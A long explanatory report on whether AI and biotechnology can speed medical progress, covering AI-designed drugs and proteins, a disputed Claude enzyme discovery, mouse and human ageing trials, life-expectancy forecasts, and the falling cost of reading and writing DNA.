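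Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in 80–90% of phase 1 trials up to 2023, well above the industry average, but in only about 40% of phase 2 trials, which is close to normal. The phase 2 figure comes from just ten drugs. These results fit the idea that AI has so far become better at designing safe, drug-like molecules than at understanding disease.

### AI in the laboratory

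AI has advanced faster in basic biology, where an experiment can give an answer in days. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking two Claude models to design small proteins that attach to 15 chosen targets. Two outside firms made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them worked, covering 14 of the targets. The models had no confirmed success in 90 attempts at the remaining target. The overall success rate was 27%, compared with a typical 10–15%. The models worked in sessions of 24 to 48 hours on a job that usually takes a specialist weeks or months, although laboratory testing still takes weeks. Anthropic cautions that a protein that binds well is only the first step towards a drug.

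Other models design enzymes and whole genomes. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and her team used AI to create a DNA-cutting enzyme that does not exist in nature (Fierce Biotech, *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*). Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in September 2025 that they had used AI to write about 300 new versions of the genome of a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen produced working viruses, but the virus has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, while the human genome has three billion.

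Some laboratories now also let AI choose the next experiment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 planned chemical mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and Ginkgo's robots tested them. After about 36,000 mixtures, the system had cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%, though staff still prepared and loaded the materials. Each round was quick because the reactions finish within hours, whereas an AI that planned mouse lifespan studies would wait two or three years for each result.

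### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic made the stronger claim, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that Claude had made a discovery with "only high-level direction" from scientists. By the company's account in Hindustan Times, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, short repeating pieces of DNA sat beside the gene for a known enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein.

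The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified it, so Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats, the extra protein and how the parts fit together. Human scientists ran all the laboratory experiments. Nobody knows what the system does, and Anthropic announced the results before other scientists had reviewed them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

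Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that research. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a summary in Russian, reports his claim that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper to Claude, and he fears that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations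 and that its biology team could not see them.

Outsiders cannot settle that dispute without Anthropic's training records. If the company is right, Claude independently found in less than a day something a specialist group had been studying for years. That would support Amodei's claim that many discoveries could be made now if someone made the connection. But the Copenhagen group already had much of the result, and Hindustan Times reports that a Stanford team had independently described a similar system, so other scientists would probably have learned of it soon without AI.

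The history of CRISPR also suggests how much work may remain after AI speeds up discovery. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, other scientists turned it into an editing tool in 2012, and British regulators approved the first treatment in 2023. Even if AI had eliminated the 25 years before the editing tool, the 11 years from tool to approved treatment would have remained.

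### Too little data and slow feedback

More fundamentally, sceptics argue that ageing research lacks the two things that made recent AI successful: abundant data and quick feedback. Language models learned from an enormous supply of writing. The medical equivalent would be detailed measurements of huge numbers of human bodies over whole lifetimes, and no such collection exists. An AI can read every paper on ageing, but these second-hand descriptions can't replace the measurements. Language models also improved because people could judge an answer in seconds, while a treatment for ageing might take decades to show its full effects.

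AlphaFold gives each side some support. It solved a problem that had defeated biologists for decades. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over half a century, each of which provided a definite answer to check against. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, points out that AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development and argues that curing cancer faces many barriers besides a lack of intelligence.

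One reply is that AI and robots can produce the missing data. In 2025, Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of 100 million cells exposed to about 1,100 drug treatments. Data on this scale should improve models of cells, but these were cancer cells in dishes, which reveal little about how a heart or a brain changes over 50 years. Experiments on worms and mice give faster feedback, but treatments that work in short-lived animals often fail in people.

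Biomarkers might provide faster feedback from humans. A blood test that reliably measured biological age could show within months whether a treatment was working. Amodei suggests that such a test may be what the field needs most, as long as a treatment cannot improve the reading without improving the patient. In the 1980s, doctors relied on a misleading measure when they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. A large trial later found that patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. Researchers would therefore have to check any measure of ageing against deaths at least once before trusting it.

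A powerful treatment would make that check much quicker. By the usual statistical standards, a trial must record roughly 31 ÷ (ln h)² deaths, where h is the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in an equally large control group. If a drug cuts the death rate by 10%, h is 0.9 and the trial needs about 2,800 deaths. If it halves the death rate, 65 are enough. With 2,000 volunteers in their late sixties, whose yearly risk of death is about 2% without the drug, researchers could detect the stronger drug's effect in just over two years. If that risk stayed constant, detecting the weaker drug's effect would take more than 70 years, so in practice they would need a far larger trial.

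This is a good answer to the claim that trials of ageing treatments must last for decades, but only for treatments that work very well and quickly. It does not address harms that appear after 20 years, which matter more to a healthy 40-year-old than to an 80-year-old. Even with a superintelligent AI, researchers would still have to wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up.

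## Whether human ageing is being slowed

People in rich countries live longer than any earlier generation, partly because fewer of them die in childhood, but this does not prove that they age more slowly. Slower ageing would appear as lower death rates late in life or, more impressively, as a risk of death that takes longer than eight years to double. Researchers have achieved something like this in mice, but there is little evidence of it in humans so far.

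### Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries

In 2024, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 to measure how quickly life expectancy at birth had risen in ten places, and how far death rates would have to fall to raise it further. InsideHook's *Have We Reached Peak Human Life Expectancy?* lists the places as Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States.

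The average gain in life expectancy over the period, excluding the United States, was 6.5 years, according to *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a report by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. But the gains mostly slowed, and each additional year required a larger cut in mortality than the one before.

The Gompertz law explains why further gains are difficult. Once few people die young, cutting the death rate at every age by a fraction c extends the average life by roughly −ln(1 − c)/b years, where b is about 0.09. Adding one year therefore requires a cut of about 9%. Halving every death rate would add only about eight years, and raising life expectancy from 85 to 100 would require a cut of 74%.

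Olshansky's team concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed" (abstract, quoted by the American Federation for Aging Research). Hong Kong was already close to those limits. At its 2019 death rates, about 13% of women and 4% of men would reach 100.

These figures are for period life expectancy, which combines one year's death rates at every age rather than following a real group of people through life. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead compares people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Among those born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. The paper uses six methods to forecast the remaining deaths among people born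 between 1939 and 2000, and all six give slower gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a drop of 37–52%. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no group born by 2000 does.

Forecasters have underestimated longevity before, so the team checked five of the methods against people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy is already known. Some forecasts were too low, but the errors were too small to explain the whole slowdown. The team also tested what would happen if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast. In Switzerland, the gain in life expectancy rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the historical pace.

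However, more than half of the Swiss slowdown comes from children under five, and 70% from people under 20. So few children now die in rich countries that preventing more of these deaths would add little to life expectancy. The contribution from people over 60 barely changes, from 0.11 years per birth year to 0.09. The study is therefore good evidence that life expectancy will rise more slowly, but much weaker evidence about ageing. Its optimistic test is also far milder than de Grey's scenario. Death rates in old age have typically fallen by 1–2% a year, and twice that is well short of the 9% that escape velocity requires.

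National averages can also hide places where life expectancy is still improving. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019. Across all regions, men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s but by only 55 days a year at the end of the period. Women's annual gains fell from 72 days to 35.

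Life expectancy gains slowed less in the regions where people already lived longest. In the top tenth of regions, men gained 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s, while women's gains fell from 60 days to 44. In the bottom tenth, men's gains fell from 129 days to 59. Bonnet and colleagues associate the overall slowdown with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in parts of Germany and France.

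If people were reaching a biological limit, gains in life expectancy should have slowed first in the leading regions. The men's figures are therefore evidence against a limit close to today's life expectancy. They do not show that men in those regions age more slowly, because wealth, smoking and migration also affect a region's death rates. By 2019, the leading region for men was the western part of inner London, which attracts wealthy people, who tend to be healthier.

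None of these studies can rule out a future treatment, because death rates reflect only the medicine that people have received. American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, after doctors began combining antiviral drugs. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have missed this fall. Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that medical breakthroughs could upset their forecasts. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024) accepts that progress is currently too slow, but calls it foolish to bet against radical life extension this century.

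This argument is stronger for 2090 than for 2032. To change death rates within six years, a drug would probably have to be in human trials already and to have worked in animals first.

### What has worked in animals

Biologists can greatly extend the lives of simple animals. Silencing a single gene in the insulin pathway can nearly double a worm's lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts. The gains in mice are smaller, but researchers have replicated some of them many times.

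The best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has funded since the early 2000s. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run each experiment in parallel, so one laboratory's mistake is less likely to produce a false positive. They use genetically varied mice because a drug might help one inbred strain by correcting a weakness that other mice do not have.

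The programme's best-known success is rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system in transplant patients. It blocks mTOR, a protein that promotes cell growth when food is plentiful. In 2009, the programme reported that rapamycin extended the lives of mice even when they first received it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in humans. Higher doses from an earlier age worked better. Most other compounds the laboratories have tested did not extend life, including resveratrol, which is found in red wine, and the diabetes drug metformin on its own.

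Drug combinations have achieved slightly more. Linda Partridge and her colleagues in Cologne reported in 2025 that rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib, which blocks a different growth signal, extend life in mice more together than either does alone. Trametinib alone added 5–10% to lifespan and rapamycin 15–20%, and the combined gain was roughly the sum of the two.

| Treatment | Animals | Age at start | Gain in lifespan |
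|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin (2009) | Genetically varied mice | 20 months | 9% in males, 14% in females* |
| Rapamycin, higher dose (2014) | Genetically varied mice | 9 months | 23% in males, 26% in females |
| Rapamycin and acarbose, a diabetes drug (2022) | Genetically varied mice | 9 months | About a third in males; no better than rapamycin alone in females |
| Rapamycin and trametinib (2025) | Hybrid mice | 6 months | 27% in males, 35% in females |
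| Three reprogramming genes (2024) | Very old male mice | 28 months | About 7% |
| A quarter less food (2002) | Labrador retrievers | 8 weeks | 16% |

\* Measured by the age at which 90% of the mice had died. The other rows use the median lifespan.

In the reprogramming study, researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio gave 124-week-old mice three genes that can return cells to a more youthful state. They reported that the treated mice lived about eighteen more weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice. The result is usually described as more than doubling remaining life, which sounds much larger because it leaves out how little time the mice had left. Doubling remaining life adds little at the very end of life, though it would revolutionise medicine if it could be done at 60.

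The drug results are harder to interpret because many laboratory mice die of tumours, which both rapamycin and trametinib suppress. Partridge's team also found less inflammation in several organs, which suggests that the drugs do more than prevent cancer. Even so, some of the 27–35% gain may come from preventing a cause of death that is less common in people, who die more often of heart disease.

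Trials in monkeys are also a reason for caution. Two American teams fed rhesus monkeys about 30% less than usual for decades, which reliably extends life in many strains of mouse. The monkeys on the reduced diet lived longer than the comparison group in Wisconsin, but not at the National Institute on Aging. The Wisconsin comparison group could eat as much as they liked of a sugary diet, while the institute's comparison group got healthier food in controlled portions. Eating less may therefore have helped mainly by preventing the harm of overeating.

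De Grey's LEV Foundation has instead tried combining treatments that are supposed to repair different kinds of damage. Its first large trial used 1,000 mice aged about 18 months. Different groups received rapamycin, stem cells from young mice, a gene therapy to lengthen the protective ends of chromosomes, a drug to kill worn-out cells, or some combination of these. The foundation aimed to extend the mice's normal lifespan of about 30 months by 12 months, or 40%. The combination fell short of this target, which was already more modest than the tripling of remaining life that de Grey once proposed as proof of the idea.

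Progress on maximum lifespan has been slow too. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record still appears to be one that lacked a working receptor for growth hormone and died in 2003, a week before its fifth birthday. Researchers have since found drugs that help ordinary mice when given in middle age, which is more useful to patients than a mutation present from conception. But escape velocity requires each generation of treatments to be better than the last, and the largest lifespan gains from drugs in mice have risen only from about 25% to about 35% since 2014.

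### Trials in people and dogs

No treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people as a whole. The Greek news report *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο*, from Newsbomb, makes this point about metformin and rapamycin, neither of which has lengthened healthy people's lives in a trial.

Drugs that act on mTOR have had mixed results in trials with older people. In 2014, Joan Mannick and colleagues reported that six weeks on a relative of rapamycin improved older volunteers' response to a flu vaccine by about 20%. In 2019, a related drug failed to reduce respiratory illness in a trial of more than a thousand older people.

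The PEARL trial tested weekly rapamycin for 48 weeks in healthy people aged 50 to 85, and 114 completed it. The drug did not reduce fat around the internal organs, the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but a trial that compares many outcomes in small groups will often find a few differences by chance. The researchers also found that their capsules delivered only about a third as much rapamycin to the blood as the commercial version, so the trial does not show whether a larger dose would work. It was also far too short and small to measure survival.

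The evidence that eating less slows ageing is similarly weak. In CALERIE, a randomised trial in healthy adults, two years of calorie restriction slowed one DNA-based measure of ageing by 2–3%, Newsbomb reports. Two other measures did not improve significantly, and nobody knows whether the participants will live longer.

The strongest recent evidence that a drug can postpone death in middle-aged people comes from outside ageing research. In a trial of 17,604 overweight adults with heart disease, 19% fewer people died on semaglutide (sold as Wegovy) than on a placebo. A lasting reduction of that size would add about 2.3 years of life, according to the Gompertz formula. But the participants already had a disease that semaglutide treats, so the result does not show that the drug slows ageing.

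Blagosklonny (2021) likewise argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that modern medicine mostly keeps people alive after they become ill, so they spend more years with disease, whereas successful treatments in animals delay the diseases themselves.

Partial reprogramming is the most ambitious approach to reach patients so far. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Life Biosciences to begin testing ER-100, a gene therapy, in people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. Doctors inject a harmless virus into the eye to deliver three of the four genes that can return an adult cell to an embryonic state. The company leaves out the fourth because it can promote cancer. The three genes stay switched off unless the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can stop the treatment. A similar gene therapy had restored some vision in mice with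 damaged optic nerves.

A trial of reprogramming in optic-nerve cells began in 2026, and Newsbomb describes it as mainly a test of safety, not an attempt to rejuvenate the body. The eye is a good place to start because it is small, largely closed off and easy for doctors to see into. For the same reasons, success there would not show that reprogramming is safe in the liver or the brain, where a few cells that lost their identity could start a tumour.

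Dogs age about seven times as fast as people, live with them and share many of their diseases, so they may provide an answer about lifespan sooner. The Labradors in the table show that a dog's lifespan can change. The San Francisco company Loyal is developing LOY-002, a daily pill for dogs aged ten or over, meant to imitate some effects of eating less. Two more of its drugs lower a growth hormone signal in large breeds, which die younger than small ones.

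In February 2025, the FDA agreed that LOY-002, Loyal's drug for dogs, had a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness", and by January 2026 it had also accepted the safety data. A reasonable expectation is a lower standard than proof, but it can lead to conditional approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it completes the main trial. For LOY-002, that trial is a placebo-controlled study of about 1,300 dogs. Loyal had hoped to have the drug on the market in 2025 but missed that date. The Dog Aging Project, led by university researchers, is separately testing rapamycin in several hundred dogs.

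### The demographers' record

Demographers have argued about the limits of life expectancy for decades, and the sceptics currently have the better record. In 1990, Olshansky and two colleagues predicted that life expectancy would level off at about 85 (88 for women and 82 for men) unless scientists learned to control ageing itself. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky recalls that his team reached this view by estimating how far death rates would have to fall. The team found a life expectancy of 100 implausible.

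More than 35 years later, life expectancy is just below 85 in Japan and slightly above it in Hong Kong. A predicted plateau with no end date can never be confirmed, because life expectancy could always rise past it the following year. But Olshansky chose 85 when Japan had the highest life expectancy, at about 79, and the figure has proved remarkably accurate.

James Vaupel and Jim Oeppen took the opposite view in 2002. Women's record life expectancy had long been rising by about three months a year, and they saw no sign that the rise was ending. At that pace the record would reach 100 in about 2060. It was 84.6 in 2000, so it should have reached about 89.3 by 2019, but women's life expectancy that year was about 88 in Hong Kong and 87.4 in Japan.

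In 2009, Vaupel and other colleagues wrote that most babies born since 2000 in long-lived countries would live to 100 if life expectancy kept rising at its historical pace. This contradicts Olshansky's ceilings on survival to 100, which are 15% for women and 5% for men. The babies will not turn 100 until the next century, but life expectancy already looks unlikely to keep rising that fast.

### The dates for escape velocity

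The escape velocity that some forecasters expect would require much larger gains than a return to the old trend would bring. 24tv.ua quotes the US Social Security Administration's life table, in which a 60-year-old man can expect another 21.79 years and a 61-year-old 21.04. A man of that age therefore loses about nine months of remaining life expectancy over the year. Medicine would have to add nine months a year to keep his remaining life expectancy constant, and more to raise it. Between 1990 and 2019, remaining life expectancy for Americans aged 65 rose by only about one month per year.

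Kurzweil says that medical progress already gives people back about four months for each year they live. Even in the leading European regions, the gain in the 2010s was smaller, at about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women.

His predicted date has also moved later. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but life expectancy in the United States rose by less than two years over the whole decade. By 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, which he repeated at the South by Southwest festival in 2024 for people who are "diligent" about their health. In interviews in 2026 he changed it to 2032, according to Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the end of ageing*.

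The 2029 forecast is hard to judge because it applies to "diligent" people, whom no life table covers separately. A fair test would be whether any large group of health-conscious people in their sixties stops losing remaining life expectancy as they age. No treatment that would achieve this is in sight. Gefen notes in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (2026) that most of the work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and often aims at particular diseases.

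De Grey's dates have been steadier. In 2006 he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years. In 2011 he gave roughly even odds of bringing ageing under control within about 25 years, and in 2021 he gave even odds for 2036. All three dates fall in the early to mid-2030s, so he has not kept postponing the goal.

His schedule for mice has fared worse. In a 2005 talk, he suggested that well-funded researchers could rejuvenate mice within ten years and do the same in humans about 15 years later. Researchers missed the mouse target, but they also never received the roughly $100 million a year he had asked for. If they succeeded in mice in 2027, his 15-year interval would put human success in 2042. To keep his 2036 date, he has to assume that work on human treatments can run well ahead of the proof in mice. Companies are already testing stem cells and damage-clearing drugs in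 humans, but none of these trials has shown rejuvenation.

Olshansky rejects the whole idea of escape velocity. In November 2026 he told Popular Mechanics that he called it "voodoo demography", according to 24tv.ua. The arithmetic behind the idea is sound, but the criticism is fair when someone predicts escape velocity will come soon without a treatment that could produce the required fall in death rates.

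He thinks ageing research could delay the diseases of old age and keep people healthy for longer, and considers it worth pursuing whether or not Kurzweil is right. But he wants researchers to measure deaths from all causes, not just from one disease. He also argues that a claim that a treatment adds 20 years of life needs evidence that people lived those extra years. That is the right standard for the full claim, though a drug that halved death rates would show much of its effect within a few years.

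*Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026), published the same month, makes the opposite case. The average person in a rich country is about 40 and life expectancy is just over 80, so researchers have four decades to develop treatments for today's middle-aged people. Like de Grey, Steele thinks each treatment can keep people alive long enough to benefit from the next. He imagines someone born in the 1950s who is saved by a polio vaccine in childhood, protected by statins in middle age and saved again by a new cancer treatment in the 2020s. He also cites recent advances, including a one-off gene-editing treatment that sharply lowers cholesterol and a trial in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin after receiving lab-grown cells.

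Forty years is a long time in medicine, so the argument is much more plausible than one that relies on 2029 or 2032. But Steele's imaginary patient lived through a period when life expectancy rose by only a few months per year, and more treatments of the same kind would probably continue that trend. Even eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in the United States, because the people saved would still be old. Steele's conclusion therefore depends on treatments for ageing itself, which have not arrived yet but might do so in time. Newsbomb adds that the age of 50 in his title is not an established scientific threshold.

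| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Olshansky (1990): life expectancy levels off near 85 | No end date | Not yet due; close so far |
| Kurzweil (2001): more than a year added every year | 2011 | Missed |
| Vaupel and Oeppen (2002): women's record reaches 100 | About 2060 | Not yet due; behind schedule |
| De Grey (2005): mice rejuvenated, with good funding | 2015 | Missed; funding never came |
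| De Grey (2006, 2011, 2021): even odds of escape velocity or control of ageing | About 2036 | Not yet due |
| Vaupel and colleagues (2009): most babies born since 2000 reach 100 | From 2100 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil (2016, 2024): escape velocity for the diligent | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil (2026): escape velocity | 2032 | Not yet due |
| Cordeiro: death becomes optional | 2045 | Not yet due |

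José Cordeiro, a futurist who has written a book on the end of death, takes his date from Kurzweil. In *Jose Cordeiro*, a Slovenian interview in Onaplus, he concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus on it.

An earlier test may come from XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition that its organisers plan to settle in 2030. To win, a team must restore at least ten years' worth of lost muscle, brain and immune function in people aged 50 to 80 with a treatment that takes no more than a year. A win would be a major medical success, but the judges will measure how well people function, not how long they live.

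### The bet on a 150-year-old

The longest-running forecast is a wager between Olshansky and the biologist Steven Austad. In 2000, Austad suggested that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and each put $150 into an investment fund. They doubled their stakes in 2016. The winner's heirs will collect the money in 2150, and Austad's side wins only if someone has reached 150 and is still of sound mind. The men hoped that their original $300 would grow to about $500 million, which would require a return of 10% a year for 150 years.

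The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at the age of 122. After 110, the risk of death is about 50% a year, so someone aged 122 would have about a one in 270 million chance of reaching 150. Without a treatment that slows ageing, Olshansky is almost certain to win the bet.

Such a treatment might not be enough either. Steele notes that several attempts to calculate a maximum human lifespan have produced figures of around 150, though biologists disagree about whether a fixed limit exists. Blagosklonny thinks there is none, because drugs and diet can raise the maximum lifespan of animals, and people have not yet tried the equivalent. Austad could be proved right well before 2150, since someone who was 50 in 2000 would turn 150 in 2100. Olshansky has to wait until everyone who was alive in 2000 has died or turned 150.

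## What synthetic biology and gene editing have delivered

Treatments for ageing are mostly still in trials, but companies have sold other biotechnology products for decades, so we can judge their record. Optimists say biology is becoming an engineering discipline and will grow as computing did. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) predicts that within two decades biotechnology will shift from industrial to personal use, as computers did. It also reports that investors have lost billions of dollars on American biotechnology over the past twenty years, and that many of the first synthetic biology companies are still struggling.

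### Design, build, test and learn

Bioengineers work in a repeating cycle. If a company wants yeast to make a fragrance, the steps are:

1. Design: choose genes for the enzymes that would turn sugar into the fragrance.
2. Build: order the DNA and put it into yeast cells.
3. Test: grow the cells and measure how much fragrance they make.
4. Learn: work out why some strains did better, and use that to choose the next designs.

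Bioengineers usually have to build a cell to find out whether a design works, whereas civil engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before building it. The Stanford review calls this way of working "Edisonian", meaning it depends on tinkering and testing. Even the simplest and best-studied microbes need more than 70 genes whose function nobody understands, so a new gene can upset a cell in ways its designer could not foresee.

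Automation mainly speeds up building and testing. Robots can handle thousands of strains at once, but yeast still needs about 90 minutes to divide, and a production run in a tank takes days. Robots therefore increase the number of designs in each cycle far more than the number of cycles in a year.

To test how much a well-equipped laboratory could do quickly, the US defence research agency DARPA gave a team at MIT and the Broad Institute 90 days to make ten molecules that it had not named in advance. The team reported in 2018 that it had built 215 strains, run 690 tests and produced the target or a close relative in six of the ten cases. By comparison, engineering yeast to make the main ingredient of one malaria drug had taken an estimated 150 person-years, but that project had to reach factory scale, whereas the DARPA team only had to show that it could make the molecules at all.

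### The price of reading and writing DNA

The best evidence for computer-like growth is the falling price of sequencing, or reading, DNA. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) figures republished in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. That is a 190,000-fold fall, compared with about 1,300-fold at the pace of Moore's law.

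The fall was far from steady, though.

| Period | Cost of one genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 15 months |
| January 2008 to October 2015 | $3 million to $1,250 | 8 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to about $500 | about 5 years |

DNA sequencing began improving fastest when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Much of the gain therefore came from this one change of method, and progress slowed once most laboratories had made it.

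Prices have fallen again since 2022. In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a machine that can read a genome for $100, half the price on the market leader's machine (San Diego Union-Tribune, 2026). Its rival Ultima Genomics now advertises an $80 genome (*Redefining high-throughput sequencing*, 2026). These claims need some care because the Chinese company MGI had already announced a $100 genome in 2020, and such prices usually cover only chemicals and disposable parts. Element's machine itself costs $689,000 (Future Timeline, 2026). Spreading that over three years, as NHGRI does in its accounts, adds $230 to each genome at 1,000 genomes a year and $23 at 10,000.

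Writing DNA is still far more expensive than reading it. Robert Carlson has collected prices since 2000, and in his table the cost of a synthetic gene falls from $4 per letter in 2003 to $0.02 in 2017, halving about every 22 months (Carlson (2022)). There has been little obvious progress since. In August 2026, BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising between $0.07 and $0.15 per letter. List prices are not strictly comparable with Carlson's figures, but the Stanford review also describes the improvement over the past decade as modest. At $0.07 per letter, writing the three billion letters of a human genome would cost $210 million, about two million times the cost of reading them. The DNA would also arrive in short pieces that the buyer would have to join.

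Carlson convincingly explains the difference between the synthetic DNA and computer chip industries. Each new generation of chips needed more transistors than the last, and this growing demand paid for better factories. A company that engineers a microbe needs only one copy of the final DNA, because the microbe then copies it for free. The price of synthetic DNA fell about as fast as demand rose, so the industry's total sales barely grew, and most of the early suppliers went bankrupt or were absorbed by other firms. Sequencing avoids this problem because every patient and tumour has different DNA to read.

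### Why cheap reading did not bring cheap cures

Sequencing has made some discoveries much easier. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, recalls that his laboratory and several others found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989 after years of work, at an estimated cost of $50 million. He thought that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same in a few days. But most patients had to wait until 2019 for a drug combination that corrects the faulty protein. Cheap sequencing would have shortened the search for the gene, but not most of the thirty years between its discovery and that treatment.

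Cystic fibrosis is also a favourable case, because a single broken gene causes it. The planners of the Human Genome Project hoped to find the inherited causes of common illnesses such as heart disease. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025) describes a 2007 British study in which more than 50 research teams compared healthy people with patients who had one of seven common diseases. The teams found 24 places in the genome that affected the risk of disease, but each effect was so small that the information was of little use to doctors.

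Collins expected this to improve within five years, as whole-genome sequencing revealed rarer variants with larger effects. The British project UK10K searched for these variants with better technology and reported in 2015 that it had found no evidence of them across a wide range of traits. By then the British government had shifted its attention to rare diseases and cancer, where a few genes matter a great deal. Sturdy concludes that the benefits to patients have so far been modest or limited to small groups.

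Someone also has to interpret each genome. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the institute's price curve for sequencing leaves out most of the later analysis, including working out what the results mean. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported in 2021 that the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. Laura Hercher, who trains counsellors, told the magazine that many women with a gene variant of unknown importance were having both breasts removed, which suggests that their surgeons had overestimated the danger.

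### Francis Collins's forecasts

Collins, who led the public effort to sequence the human genome, made forecasts that are unusually easy to check. Around 2000 he listed what he expected genetics to achieve by 2010, 2020 and 2030, and he reproduced the lists in a 2010 talk, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests predict a dozen conditions | 2010 | Patients could buy them | Met |
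| Clinics widely offer genetic testing of embryos, amid fierce debate | 2010 | Both happened | Met |
| The US bans genetic discrimination | 2010 | A 2008 law covers jobs and health insurance but not life insurance | Partly met |
| Many family doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Most doctors still found the results hard to use in 2021 | Missed |
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | It worked in small trials; first US approval in 2017 | Partly met |
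| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and similar diseases reach the market | 2020 | New cholesterol drugs in 2015, but little for the two named diseases | Partly met |
| Doctors match cancer drugs to the tumour's genes | 2020 | Routine in some cancers | Partly met |
| Doctors routinely check genes before prescribing many drugs | 2020 | Still rare | Missed |
| Genetics transforms the diagnosis of mental illness | 2020 | Doctors still rely on symptoms | Missed |
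| New methods suggest that inherited gene therapy could be safe | 2020 | Researchers still could not control the edits well enough | Missed |
| A genome costs less than $1,000 | 2030 | One company claimed this in 2014 | Met early |

Collins was more generous, and in 2010 he thought all his predictions for that year had come true, with some caveats. His claim about family doctors is the hardest to defend. The words "many" and "begin" leave room for argument, but Hercher says medicine remains well short of that goal.

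Forecasts about tools and tests were the most accurate, and those about everyday medical practice were the least. The clot-preventing drug Plavix shows why. Collins noted that it does not work for about 30% of Americans, that scientists had traced this to variations in one gene, and that regulators had put a prominent warning on the label. A cheap test can identify the people affected. Yet Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told GEN in 2021 that testing before prescription was still relatively rare, partly because doctors did not know how to use the results and insurers often would not pay.

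The best of the 2020 results is in cancer treatment, where oncologists now routinely choose drugs based on the mutations in lung, breast and bowel tumours. But John Marquart and colleagues estimated in 2018 that only about 8% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and that about 5% would benefit.

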